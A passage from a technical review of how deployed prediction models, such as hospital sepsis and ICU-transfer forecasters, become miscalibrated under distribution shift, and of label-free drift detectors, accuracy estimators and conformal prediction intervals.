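| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in how common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

The decline was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the patients. Missing inputs were associated with a lower slope in all 12 versions of the regression that Kopanitsa tried, while the association for demographics was in the expected direction in only six. In Systems A and B, the inputs that went missing more often were mainly recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms that staff had not yet completed.

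Late data can make a model overconfident even if the patients stay the same, because the model has less information than it had in training but its forecasts are just as sharp. Suppose a patient's log-odds of sepsis rise by 1 for every standard deviation of some blood measurement. The latest result is late, so the system uses an older one that has a correlation of 0.7 with the current value. A patient whose old result was 2 standard deviations above average is now, on average, only 1.4 above. The model still adds 2 to the log-odds when about 1.4 is justified, and the calibration slope falls to about 0.7.

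A hospital can count missing inputs as soon as the model runs, without waiting for outcomes, which makes them an attractive warning sign. Kopanitsa reports that missing inputs increased either before calibration declined or at the same time. When outcomes take weeks to arrive, a signal that appears only as calibration declines is still useful, though less so than one that reliably appears earlier.

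The evidence for a causal link is weaker. Missing inputs and miscalibration both increased over the study, and two things that increase over the same period will correlate whether or not one causes the other. A third change could also cause both, such as a new admissions procedure that delays the recording of vital signs and alters which patients staff send to intensive care. If the regressions used monthly data, each system supplied at most 24 points, and the reported margins of error look narrow for such a small sample.

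Because all four systems got worse, the study can't show how often missing inputs would raise a false alarm in a system that stayed calibrated. Outsiders would find it hard to check the results, since Kopanitsa is the only author, the systems are anonymous and access to the data is restricted. It would be premature to treat the sizes of these effects as typical of other hospitals.

### When staff act on a forecast

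Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from successful treatment. Suppose System A gives each of 100 patients an 80% risk of transfer to intensive care, and 80 of them would need it without earlier treatment. The ward team sees the forecasts, treats these patients earlier and prevents 15 of the transfers. The record then shows 65 transfers among the 100 patients, the same result as the calculation for System A, even though 80% was the correct risk without earlier treatment.

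Kopanitsa acknowledges but does not model this kind of feedback. The pattern across the four systems is compatible with it. The slopes fell most in System A, which put patients on a list for the ward team to review, and System B, which sent real-time alerts. They fell less in Systems C and D, which only displayed their results during diagnosis or in radiology reports. But A and B also depended most on fast-moving data such as vital signs, so the missing-data explanation predicts the same pattern. How often staff acknowledged or overrode the alerts had almost no link with the slope, which is weak evidence against feedback as the main cause.

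Acting on a forecast can also make a model look better than it is. Researchers often count a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them for a patient who doesn't need them, the false alarm may enter the record as a correct forecast.

### How long outcomes take to arrive

Outcomes usually became available after 24–72 hours for System A, 3–14 days for System B, 2–8 weeks for System C, and 7–30 days for System D. For System B, clinicians first had to settle on a diagnosis of sepsis. System D forecast bad outcomes over a 30-day window, and nobody can confirm that a patient has avoided one until the window ends. Its figure must therefore either cover only patients who had a bad outcome or count from the end of the window.

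With the longest of these delays, a hospital could not finish checking System C's January forecasts until the last week of March. If System C had a fault, it would have continued to produce forecasts with that fault for two months. A record of outcomes is therefore always out of date, by an amount that depends on the outcome.

### A thyroid cancer model at a second hospital

Preserved ranking can hide much larger errors than System A's. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that forecasts whether a patient's thyroid cancer will become resistant to radioactive iodine, a common treatment that works only if the tumour absorbs it. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It was trained on 212 patients, of whom 32 developed resistance. The paper is a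 validation study rather than a record of a system in use, but it shows what a hospital might get if it adopted a model from elsewhere.

| | Test patients at the home hospital | Patients at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (of whom resistant) | 90 (14) | 122 (18) |
| AUROC | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Calibration slope | 0.366 | 0.304 |
| Average stated risk | 7.3% | 24.1% |
| Observed frequency | 15.6% | 14.8% |
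| High-risk group: stated risk, observed frequency | 41%, 75% | 68%, 37% |
| Brier score | 0.078 | 0.144 |
| Brier score from always stating the observed frequency | 0.131 | 0.126 |

The AUROC was almost the same at both hospitals. At the second, however, assigning every patient a risk of 14.8% would have given a better Brier score than the model's. With only 18 resistant cases, this difference could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the overestimate in the high-risk group, where the model's probabilities implied about 29 cases among 43 patients and there were 16.

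Tan and colleagues describe this as a marked deterioration at the new site. That is true of the average risk, but the slope was already 0.366 at the hospital where the model was developed. The forecasts there were far too extreme, probably because 32 cases are too few to learn from. That hospital's test set included 61 patients with an average stated risk that rounds to zero, and two of them developed resistance.

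The predicted risks were too low on average at the home hospital and too high at the second. A correction fitted to the home patients would have raised the forecasts for the high-risk group and so worsened the errors at the second hospital. This supports Tan and colleagues' advice that each hospital should recalibrate the model on its own patients.

Two kinds of incomplete data may have contributed to the model's apparent overconfidence. One of its most influential inputs was a mutation in the TERT gene, which only 16 of the training patients had, but 24% of patients at the second hospital had it. The second hospital also followed its patients for a median of only 16 months, compared with more than 30 at the first. Some patients whom the model rated as high-risk may have developed resistance after follow-up ended, in which case the model was less overconfident than it appeared.

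### The Epic Sepsis Model

The hospital forecasting system with the longest public record is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates each patient's sepsis score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that Epic's sepsis prediction model performed badly there. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives the result as an AUROC of 0.63. At a common alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic had reported better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than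 claimed*, one of the researchers did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but objected that it defined sepsis from billing codes alone. A model's measured accuracy can therefore depend on which record of outcomes it is tested against.

A later study found a reason why earlier tests may have overstated the model's accuracy. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an analysis of 77,000 adult patients. The AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers included forecasts from the whole hospital stay. It was 0.62 for forecasts made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, close to guessing, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some inputs, such as tests and treatments, reflected doctors' existing suspicions. If so, the model had little evidence to use before doctors acted, when an early warning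 would have helped.

Alert timing was no better in two Houston emergency departments during 2023. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that alerts came six hours or less before sepsis in only 14.7% of cases, and that the median warning time was zero. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common.

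Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which replaced the original regression with a set of decision trees and let hospitals adjust the model to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version kept most of its advantage on forecasts made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. These are large improvements, so the results from 2021 are not a fair basis for judging the current model.

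Missing inputs are still a problem. The new version is unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, and Epic recommends ignoring its scores in that case. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The accuracy figures do not cover these patients, who became ill before the model could give a usable forecast.

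Most of this evidence concerns ranking and timing, because Epic's score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a probability. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at nine hospitals in the northeastern United States and point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Even among the few patients with very high scores, fewer than half developed sepsis. A doctor who read the score as a percentage would therefore be badly overconfident. The score's meaning also varies between health systems. Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in one system and at 37 in another to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

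Dutta and colleagues detected no drift over almost six months, but they looked for it in the AUROC and a related measure of how well the model picks out sepsis cases, not in calibration. Their result need not contradict the decline in Kopanitsa's four systems, since System A would also have looked nearly stable by those measures in its first six months.

Measured performance also depends on which forecasts are scored. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the second version, without local adjustment, at three hospitals around Boston. Scoring each hospital stay once, by its highest relevant score, gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Scoring forecasts hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true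 one. Scoring by stay resembles the forecaster's dilemma, because the researchers choose which scores to count after they know who became ill. Hourly scoring is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

### Google Flu Trends

The best-known case outside hospitals is Google's flu estimates, published from 2008 to 2015. Google used the frequency of certain searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness, a week or two before the official figures came out. The estimates were far too low during the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began in spring, outside the usual season. Google revised the model, but at the peak of the 2012–13 flu season its estimate was roughly double the official figure.

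One likely cause was a concept shift. News about flu can prompt healthy people to search for symptoms, so the same number of searches no longer corresponds to the same number of patients. The case is weaker evidence about stated confidence, because Google published a single estimate for each week, but it shows that errors can persist even when the true figures arrive within two weeks.

### Why published failures are not a rate

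Field records reveal problems that an experimenter might never think to create. A researcher can delete strong cyclones from a training set, but would probably not simulate staff who complete a form an hour later than they did last year, or a ward team that prevents the event the model forecast. Only field records show how such problems combine and how long a fault can last before anyone can measure it. However, several causes change at once in the field, as they did in Kopanitsa's study, and nobody can rerun the year with one of them held fixed.

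Field records also cannot show how common such failures are. Ten published failures could come from 20 systems in use or from 2,000. Researchers have more reason to investigate a model that is widely used or under suspicion, and a hospital that finds its model working as expected has little reason to write a paper about it. Both tendencies would make failures look more common than they are.

Overconfidence can go unrecorded because many researchers never check calibration. Gulyás-Oldal, Gálóczi and colleagues (2026), in *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, appraised 80 studies of AI models for dealing with antibiotic resistance. All 80 reported discrimination, but only 23% assessed calibration, and none of the 18 deep-learning studies reported it. In most of these studies, an overconfident model with a good AUROC would look successful. The selection favoured studies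 that had tested their models on outside data, so calibration checks may be even rarer across the whole field.

Some models stay calibrated. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese study of hospital readmissions in which a logistic regression kept a calibration slope near 1 on patients from later years, while more complex tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. This narrative review did not formally assess the quality of its sources, so it can't supply a rate either. It also found that researchers had not systematically assessed how miscalibration harms patients.

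Estimating a rate would require a list of systems drawn up before anyone knew how well they were working, and calibration results for every system on it. The published record falls far short of that, even for Epic's model. The evaluation by Wong and colleagues covers four healthcare organisations, but they report that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version in August 2025 and that more than 100 were still using the first.

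## Methods that warn before outcomes are known

Outcomes can take weeks to arrive, but a model's inputs and forecasts are available immediately. Several kinds of methods use them to give an earlier warning. Some test whether the inputs have changed, some score how unusual a single input is or how much several models disagree about it, and some estimate the model's accuracy from its stated confidence.

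### Tests for changed inputs

The simplest methods compare a set of old inputs, usually from the training data, with a recent batch. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test does this for one variable. For every value $x$ it takes the share of old inputs at or below $x$ and the same share of new inputs, and finds the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_x \big|F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)\big|.$$

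Chance alone produces some gap, so with $n$ inputs in each set, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level only when $D$ exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$.

Suppose temperature readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, and a weather service installs new thermometers that read 0.1 degrees too high. The true gap between the old and new distributions is then about 0.005. With 1,000 readings in each set, the alarm threshold is 0.061, so the change will rarely cause an alarm. With a million readings in each set, the threshold is 0.0019 and an alarm is practically certain, although 0.1 degrees makes hardly any difference to a forecast of electricity demand. With only 100 readings in each set, the threshold is 0.19, so the test would usually miss a real warming of two degrees, which creates a gap of 0.10.

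Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many variables at once. It uses a similarity function $k$, which is 1 for two identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If $X$ and $X'$ are random old cases and $Z$ and $Z'$ random new ones, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Z,Z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Z).$$

The three terms cancel if old and new cases come from the same distribution. Otherwise, cases resemble others from their own set more than cases from the other set, and the result is positive. The test then shuffles the old and new cases together many times and recomputes the result each time, which shows how large a value chance can produce.

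A third option is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and test it on held-out cases. If the data have not changed, its AUROC should be about 0.5. The classifier's weights can also show which variables changed.

These tests normally assume that cases are independent, which is seldom true of time series. Temperatures on consecutive days are similar, so a week of them contains less information than seven independent readings, and the tests raise false alarms more often than their stated rate. Seasons also trigger alarms. July differs from the yearly average every year, but a model trained on ten Julys can forecast it well.

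A more basic problem is that these tests don't account for the forecasting model. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that shows why this matters.

 

Let $r$ be how much more common a kind of case has become, so that $r = 2$ for one that is twice as common as before. The loss of accuracy is

$$\text{old accuracy} - \text{new accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(r - 1)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the model is wrong}\}\big].$$

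A shift in the inputs lowers accuracy if it makes the cases that the model gets wrong more common, and raises accuracy if it makes them rarer. An input test responds to both in the same way. It also responds to changes among cases that the model always gets right, which don't affect accuracy.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that such alarms lead to unnecessary retraining. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured the effect of retraining in a simulation where the inputs changed but their relation to the outcome did not. Retraining after the alarm used 2,000 labelled cases and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896.

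Each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. When nothing has changed, a monitor that tests 14 independent variables every day at the 5% significance level will raise at least one false alarm on about half of all days, since $1 - 0.95^{14} = 0.51$. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 variables. The population stability index (PSI), which is common in banking, performed worst on small batches. It sorts a variable into bins and adds up $(p_i - q_i)\ln(p_i/q_i)$, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the new and old shares of bin $i$. When the data had not changed, it still raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on fewer than two days with batches of 200, and on none with batches of 300 or more. The false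 alarms were mostly due to sampling noise. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone gives an index of about $9/n$ for a batch of size $n$. For a batch of 50 that is 0.18, close to the customary alarm threshold of 0.2.

To test the methods, Singh gradually shifted the age variable by 5 to 20 years. The KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with a shift, and the classifier on up to 46%. MMD detected almost nothing, probably because age was only one of 14 variables in its measure of similarity.

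Singh's false-alarm counts for the KS test are harder to interpret. The test raised a total of 11 alarms in 1,500 unchanged days, although even one test a day at the 5% level should produce about 75. Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the detailed results list the same counts with and without it, so the experiment doesn't show how much the correction helps.

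### Scores for unusual inputs

An input test needs a batch, and by the time a batch has accumulated, someone may have acted on the first bad forecast. Unusual-input scores, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection, judge each case alone. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input $x$ lies from the training average $\mu$, allowing for the variables' spread and correlations through their covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

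$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

If summer temperature and the previous day's electricity demand have a correlation of 0.9, a day on which both are 2 standard deviations above average has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1, which is fairly ordinary. A day with temperature 2 standard deviations above average and demand 2 below has a distance of 8.9. Checking each variable separately would treat the two days alike. Developers usually set the alarm threshold at the distance that 95% of ordinary held-out cases stay under.

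Other scores use the distance to the nearest training cases, or compute distances using a neural network's internal features instead of the raw inputs. The simplest score uses the model's highest class probability and treats low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input. This score can fail badly on inputs far from the training data, because ReLU classifiers tend to become more confident there.

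*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that scores based on features or confidence have errors that no tuning can remove. These scores measure whether an input produces an unusual internal representation or an uncertain prediction, not whether it comes from a new distribution. A network trained to separate known cases may discard the features that would distinguish a new kind of case. The best measure of distance also depends on what the new cases look like, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

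Results on time series have been weak. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) trained networks on half the classes in each of 13 data sets, such as hand movements and sensor recordings, and tested whether eight existing methods could detect examples from the other half. Most of the methods were unreliable. The researchers also compared ways to vary the training data, and even the best gave an AUROC of only 0.634, averaged over the detection methods. Methods that modelled the network's internal features did better than those based on its output. The study tested classification, whereas a forecasting model more often meets a familiar kind of series in an unfamiliar state than a completely new class.

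### Disagreement as an alarm

Members of an ensemble tend to disagree where the training data don't determine the answer, so a rise in disagreement can serve as a warning. Disagreement has the advantage of depending on the model's predictions, not only on the inputs. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement to raise an alarm only when a shift in the data worsens the model's performance.

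Nguyen and colleagues' method, CALD, deliberately creates disagreement. They designed it for TabPFN and TabICL, two general-purpose models that classify the rows of a table using labelled examples included in the input.

1. The developer sets aside some labelled cases, called anchors, from the familiar data.
2. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model with two aims, which are to give the right answers for the anchors and to contradict the model's original answers for a new batch.
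3. It then measures the model's logarithmic score on the anchors. If the new batch resembles the anchors, the two aims conflict and this score stays high (that is, bad). If the batch is different, the model can satisfy both aims and the score falls.
4. The developer repeats the procedure on, say, 50 batches of familiar data. An alarm follows if the score for the new batch is lower than about 95% of those.

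A good score on the anchors is therefore the warning sign. If the new batch comes from the same distribution as the familiar ones and the developer fixed the settings in advance, the chance of a false alarm is at most $0.05 + 1/51$, or about 7%. The method has no comparable guarantee of detecting realistic shifts. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently extreme shift lowers the anchor score on average, but they checked the proof's condition on ten data sets and none satisfied it. Direct measurements, however, showed the expected difference in conflict between the two aims on nine of the ten.

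Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all members share, as when every model learned from the same incomplete outcome records.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

An alarm that something has changed does not show how much worse the forecasts are. The most direct way to estimate their accuracy is to average the model's confidence in its answers. If the model is calibrated on the new cases and the average is 0.85, about 85% of the answers should be right. This estimate will be too high if the model has become overconfident.

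Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, needs only a weaker link between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 validation cases wrong, an error of 10%. The developer sorts the cases by confidence and finds the level below which 100 of them fall, say 0.62. In a new batch of 1,000 cases without outcomes, 180 fall below 0.62, so the estimated error is 18%. In symbols, with $s(x)$ for the confidence score, ATC chooses $t$ so that

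$$P_{\text{old}}\big(s(x) < t\big) = \text{old error}, \qquad \text{estimated new error} = P_{\text{new}}\big(s(x) < t\big).$$

Only the totals have to match, so the 100 cases below the threshold need not be the 100 wrong ones. ATC therefore still works when a model overstates its confidence by the same amount everywhere. It also gives a rough estimate of overconfidence. If the new forecasts average 0.93 confidence and ATC estimates 82% accuracy, the model appears to be overconfident by 11 percentage points.

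On the image and text benchmarks of the time, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the old threshold may not fit the new cases. Those results also don't settle whether ATC is better than simple average confidence. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) found that average confidence beat more complex estimators in many simulated covariate shifts, but that the ranking depended heavily on the case.

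Importance weighting estimates a model's current accuracy from old outcomes instead of from its confidence. Suppose a hospital model is right for 95% of adults and 70% of children, and children go from 10% of patients to 40%. Each child in the old records then counts as four cases and each adult as two thirds of a case, which lowers the estimated accuracy from 92.5% to 85%. This estimate is correct if accuracy within each group has not changed, and it requires some old cases of every kind that now occurs. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, developed another estimator for the same situation because they considered tests for changed inputs a poor measure of how a shift affects performance.

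### What inputs alone cannot reveal

All of these methods depend on an assumption about how the new outcomes relate to the inputs. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time if nothing has changed since validation, but only 70% of the time if outcomes now depend on the inputs differently, even though the inputs have exactly the same distribution in both cases.

A method without new outcomes can use only the model, the old data and the new inputs. All of these are the same in both worlds, so its estimate $A$ has the same distribution in both. Whatever value $A$ takes,

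$$|A - 0.9| + |A - 0.7| \ge 0.2,$$

so the average error must be at least 10 percentage points in one of the two worlds. More inputs don't help, and neither does a better algorithm. The same reasoning applies to alarms. A detector that raises a false alarm on 5% of batches in the first world will also raise an alarm on exactly 5% of batches in the second, where every batch deserves one.

For example, suppose a gym chain uses a model to forecast whether each of 1,000 members will renew. A cheaper rival then opens nearby. The model has no input for rivals, and at first the members' ages, contracts and past visits look the same as before.

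| Stated confidence | Forecasts | Right before the rival opened | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 100 | 63 | 50 |
| 0.93 | 900 | 837 | 650 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 700 |

The model was perfectly calibrated before the rival opened. Any ATC threshold between 0.63 and 0.93 has 10% of the forecasts below it before and after the opening, so the estimated accuracy stays at 90% while the true accuracy falls to 70%. Average confidence also stays at 90%. Importance weighting gives every old case a weight of 1, so its estimate is 90% too. The KS test, MMD and the classifier have no change to detect. After the opening, 250 of the 900 most confident forecasts are wrong, about four times as many as the model's probabilities imply.

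Garg and colleagues prove that the old data and new inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if, together with some assumption, they also determine the new relation between inputs and outcomes. Covariate shift and label shift are two such assumptions, but they can give different answers for the same inputs.

Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have influenza, and fever occurs in 90% of patients with influenza and 10% of those without it. A calibrated model gives a patient with fever a 50% risk of influenza and a patient without fever a 1.2% risk. One month, the share of patients with fever rises from 18% to 50%. If a neighbouring clinic has begun to refer its feverish patients, this may be a covariate shift, in which case the model's risks are still right. If an influenza wave has begun, it is a label shift. Half of all patients then have influenza, and the true risks are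 90% with fever and 10% without. The model is now far too confident that patients without fever do not have influenza. The clinic cannot tell from temperatures alone which shift has occurred.

Concept shifts often change the inputs too. Gym members who plan to leave will probably visit less, and a demand model that uses yesterday's demand as an input will soon receive unusual values after a lockdown begins. These changes can give a useful warning, but they may not appear, and their size may not match the increase in the model's error.

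### How the methods compare in tests

Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 other detectors on 14 shifts. Seven came from tabular data, such as census and bank records, and seven from images or text that another network had turned into numbers. The researchers classed the seven shifts that reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points as harmful. They gave every detector batches of 128 cases and set it to raise an alarm on 5% of unchanged batches. The table shows averages of their results for some of the detectors.

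| Detector | Harmful shifts detected | False alarms, all seven harmless shifts | False alarms, five harmless shifts in ordinary tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on the model's features | 94% | 83% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 87% | 97% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% | 41% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 55% | 66% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% | 58% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% | 56% |

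MMD detected nearly every harmful shift mainly because it raised an alarm at nearly every shift. On the census data, where the shift improved accuracy by 9.4 points, 12 of the 15 comparison detectors raised an alarm every time, while CALD never did. But CALD's overall advantage is modest. With TabICL, it detected as many harmful shifts as the model's plain confidence did and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues also chose one of CALD's settings separately for each data set with access to the shifted data, although they report that a fixed setting gave similar average detection.

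This test also measures loss of accuracy but not of calibration, so a shift that left accuracy unchanged but made the stated probabilities much too extreme would count as harmless. Some alarms in the "harmless" columns may therefore have been useful, and so may some alarms on the two shifts that reduced accuracy by just under the limit.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the impossibility argument in a separate experiment. They changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in ten data sets without changing the inputs, which reduced accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. CALD was close to useless for detecting this change on nine of the ten, where its AUROC for telling changed batches from unchanged ones stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. When they instead changed how common each outcome was, accuracy hardly moved, but the AUROC was at least 0.92 on seven of the ten. These results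 match what the argument implies, though the experiment used only two random seeds per data set.

Oda found the same in simulated data streams. A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones raised no false alarms and detected every change in the inputs alone within about 1,000 cases, but it missed all 20 changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Oda's own monitor detected all 20, but it needs outcomes.

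The most informative recent test of accuracy estimates is *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* by Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026). They used records from a music streaming service to forecast which subscribers would leave. In one scenario, users really became less active. In another, the database join that attaches each user's activity to their account failed, which replaced the activity of a random half of users with zeros. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted leavers who did leave with the share of actual leavers the model found.

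| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting worked almost perfectly when behaviour changed, but when the join failed it did worse than assuming nothing had changed. In the old data, users with zero activity had stopped listening and were likely to leave. The failed join recorded zero activity for people who were still listening, so the method treated them as likely to leave too. Optimal transport matches each new case with an old one and copies its outcome, which suits a recording fault but not a change in behaviour. When both changes happened together, neither method did better than assuming nothing had changed.

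Leest and colleagues propose reproducing known recording faults in the old, labelled data, adjusting for the change in population, and then scoring the model. On 12 tabular data sets with missing inputs, the average error in estimated accuracy was 1.7 percentage points with this method, 2.6 with importance weighting, and 3.4 when assuming no change. For these figures, they assumed that engineers had correctly identified every fault. When several faults occurred at once, the estimates got worse as more faults went unidentified.

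They also followed the streaming model for 12 simulated weeks, with outcomes arriving after 37 days. The estimates were better than importance weighting on average, but they missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled from the week before. The researchers could not establish the cause, but it was not the faults they had added. A concept shift would fit, and the 37-day wait for outcomes matters most in that case.

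### Which gaps each method can reveal

| What is incomplete | Changed-input tests and unusual-input scores | Ensemble disagreement | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data lack the present conditions | Often reveal it, if the conditions look unusual in the variables measured | Often reveals it, unless the members extrapolate alike | Unreliable, because no similar old cases exist |
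| A variable that matters was never recorded | Only if it also affects recorded inputs | Only if it also affects recorded inputs | No |
| The records miss some outcomes | No | No | No, because the old accuracy is itself wrong |
| Outcomes exist only for selected cases | Can show that the other cases have different inputs | Sometimes, for the same reason | Only if selection depends on recorded inputs and similar cases have outcomes |
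| Inputs are missing when the forecast is due | Batch tests often do; single-case scores may not | Sometimes | Misleading unless someone has identified the fault |
| Outcomes have come to depend on inputs differently | Only if the inputs change too | Only if the inputs change too | No |

A score computed for a single case can be especially misleading when inputs are missing. Software often replaces a missing value with the training average, which makes the case look more typical. A test on a batch of cases may detect the resulting cluster of identical values, but counting missing inputs directly, as hospitals can, is simpler and does not depend on how the software fills them in.

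A developer can combine these methods, for instance by using an input test to find a change and an accuracy estimate to judge whether it matters. The combination only helps with shifts that are detectable in the inputs.

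## Methods that check forecasts as outcomes arrive

No test of the inputs could have detected the change when the rival gym opened, but membership losses in the first months would have revealed it. A forecaster can use outcomes as they arrive to set the width of the next intervals, as conformal prediction does, or to test whether the stated probabilities are still accurate.

### Split conformal prediction

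Conformal prediction builds intervals from a model's past errors, and it works with any model. Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, describe a simple version, split conformal prediction, in five steps:

1. Divide the past data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the model on the training set.
3. Forecast each of the $n$ calibration cases and record the size of the error, $S_i = |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$.
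4. Sort the errors and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the share of misses that the user accepts. Call it $\hat{q}$.
5. For a new case with forecast $\hat{y}$, give the interval from $\hat{y} - \hat{q}$ to $\hat{y} + \hat{q}$.

With 99 calibration errors and a target coverage of 90%, $\hat{q}$ is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 3 gigawatts and the model forecasts demand of 40 gigawatts, the interval runs from 37 to 43 gigawatts.

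The method guarantees that

$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the interval contains the outcome}) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper limit assumes that no two errors are equal. The proof is short. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the 99 old errors and itself, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. Nothing here requires a bell curve or a good model. A bad model just gets wide intervals.

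The guarantee requires old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution meet this condition, but time series seldom do. In the earlier example where an unrecorded variable $z$ is 0 throughout the training period, conformal prediction would also give an interval of about $x \pm 1.64$, and those intervals would miss nearly every outcome once $z$ became 1. The condition also fails if outcomes exist only for selected cases, such as the applicants a bank chose to lend to.

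Setting data aside for calibration leaves little for training when a series is short. Achour and colleagues point out that general-purpose time series models need no training on the user's own series, so nearly all of it can go to calibration. In their tests with limited data, conformal intervals built on these models were more reliable than those built on older methods, because more data went to calibration and the models were more accurate.

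### Why average coverage is not enough

The coverage guarantee is an average over all cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a model has memorised 90% of the cases it will receive and learned nothing useful about the rest. It can reach 90% coverage by covering every memorised case and none of the others.

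Ideally, an interval would have 90% coverage for every possible input $x$:

$$P(\text{the interval contains the outcome} \mid X = x) \ge 0.9 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that, without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful guarantee that its prediction sets will contain the true outcome at the stated rate for every input value. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) summarises the older form of the result, in which any method with such a guarantee must produce trivial prediction sets when the inputs are continuous, such as an interval covering every possible outcome.

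Suppose, for example, that outcomes behave unusually for one input in a million, such as temperatures within a tiny range. A thousand past cases will almost certainly include none from that range, so the data look the same whether or not outcomes behave unusually there. A method that guarantees 90% coverage in that range must therefore allow for any outcome there. Since the range could be anywhere, the method must allow for any outcome for every input.

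The forecaster can achieve a weaker goal by choosing groups in advance, such as summer and winter days, and calibrating each one separately. Each group then has its own guarantee, but fewer errors to calibrate on. With a 90% target, a group needs at least nine errors. With eight, the formula requires the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinite. Separate calibration also only helps if the forecaster chooses the right groups.

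### Coverage when inputs are missing

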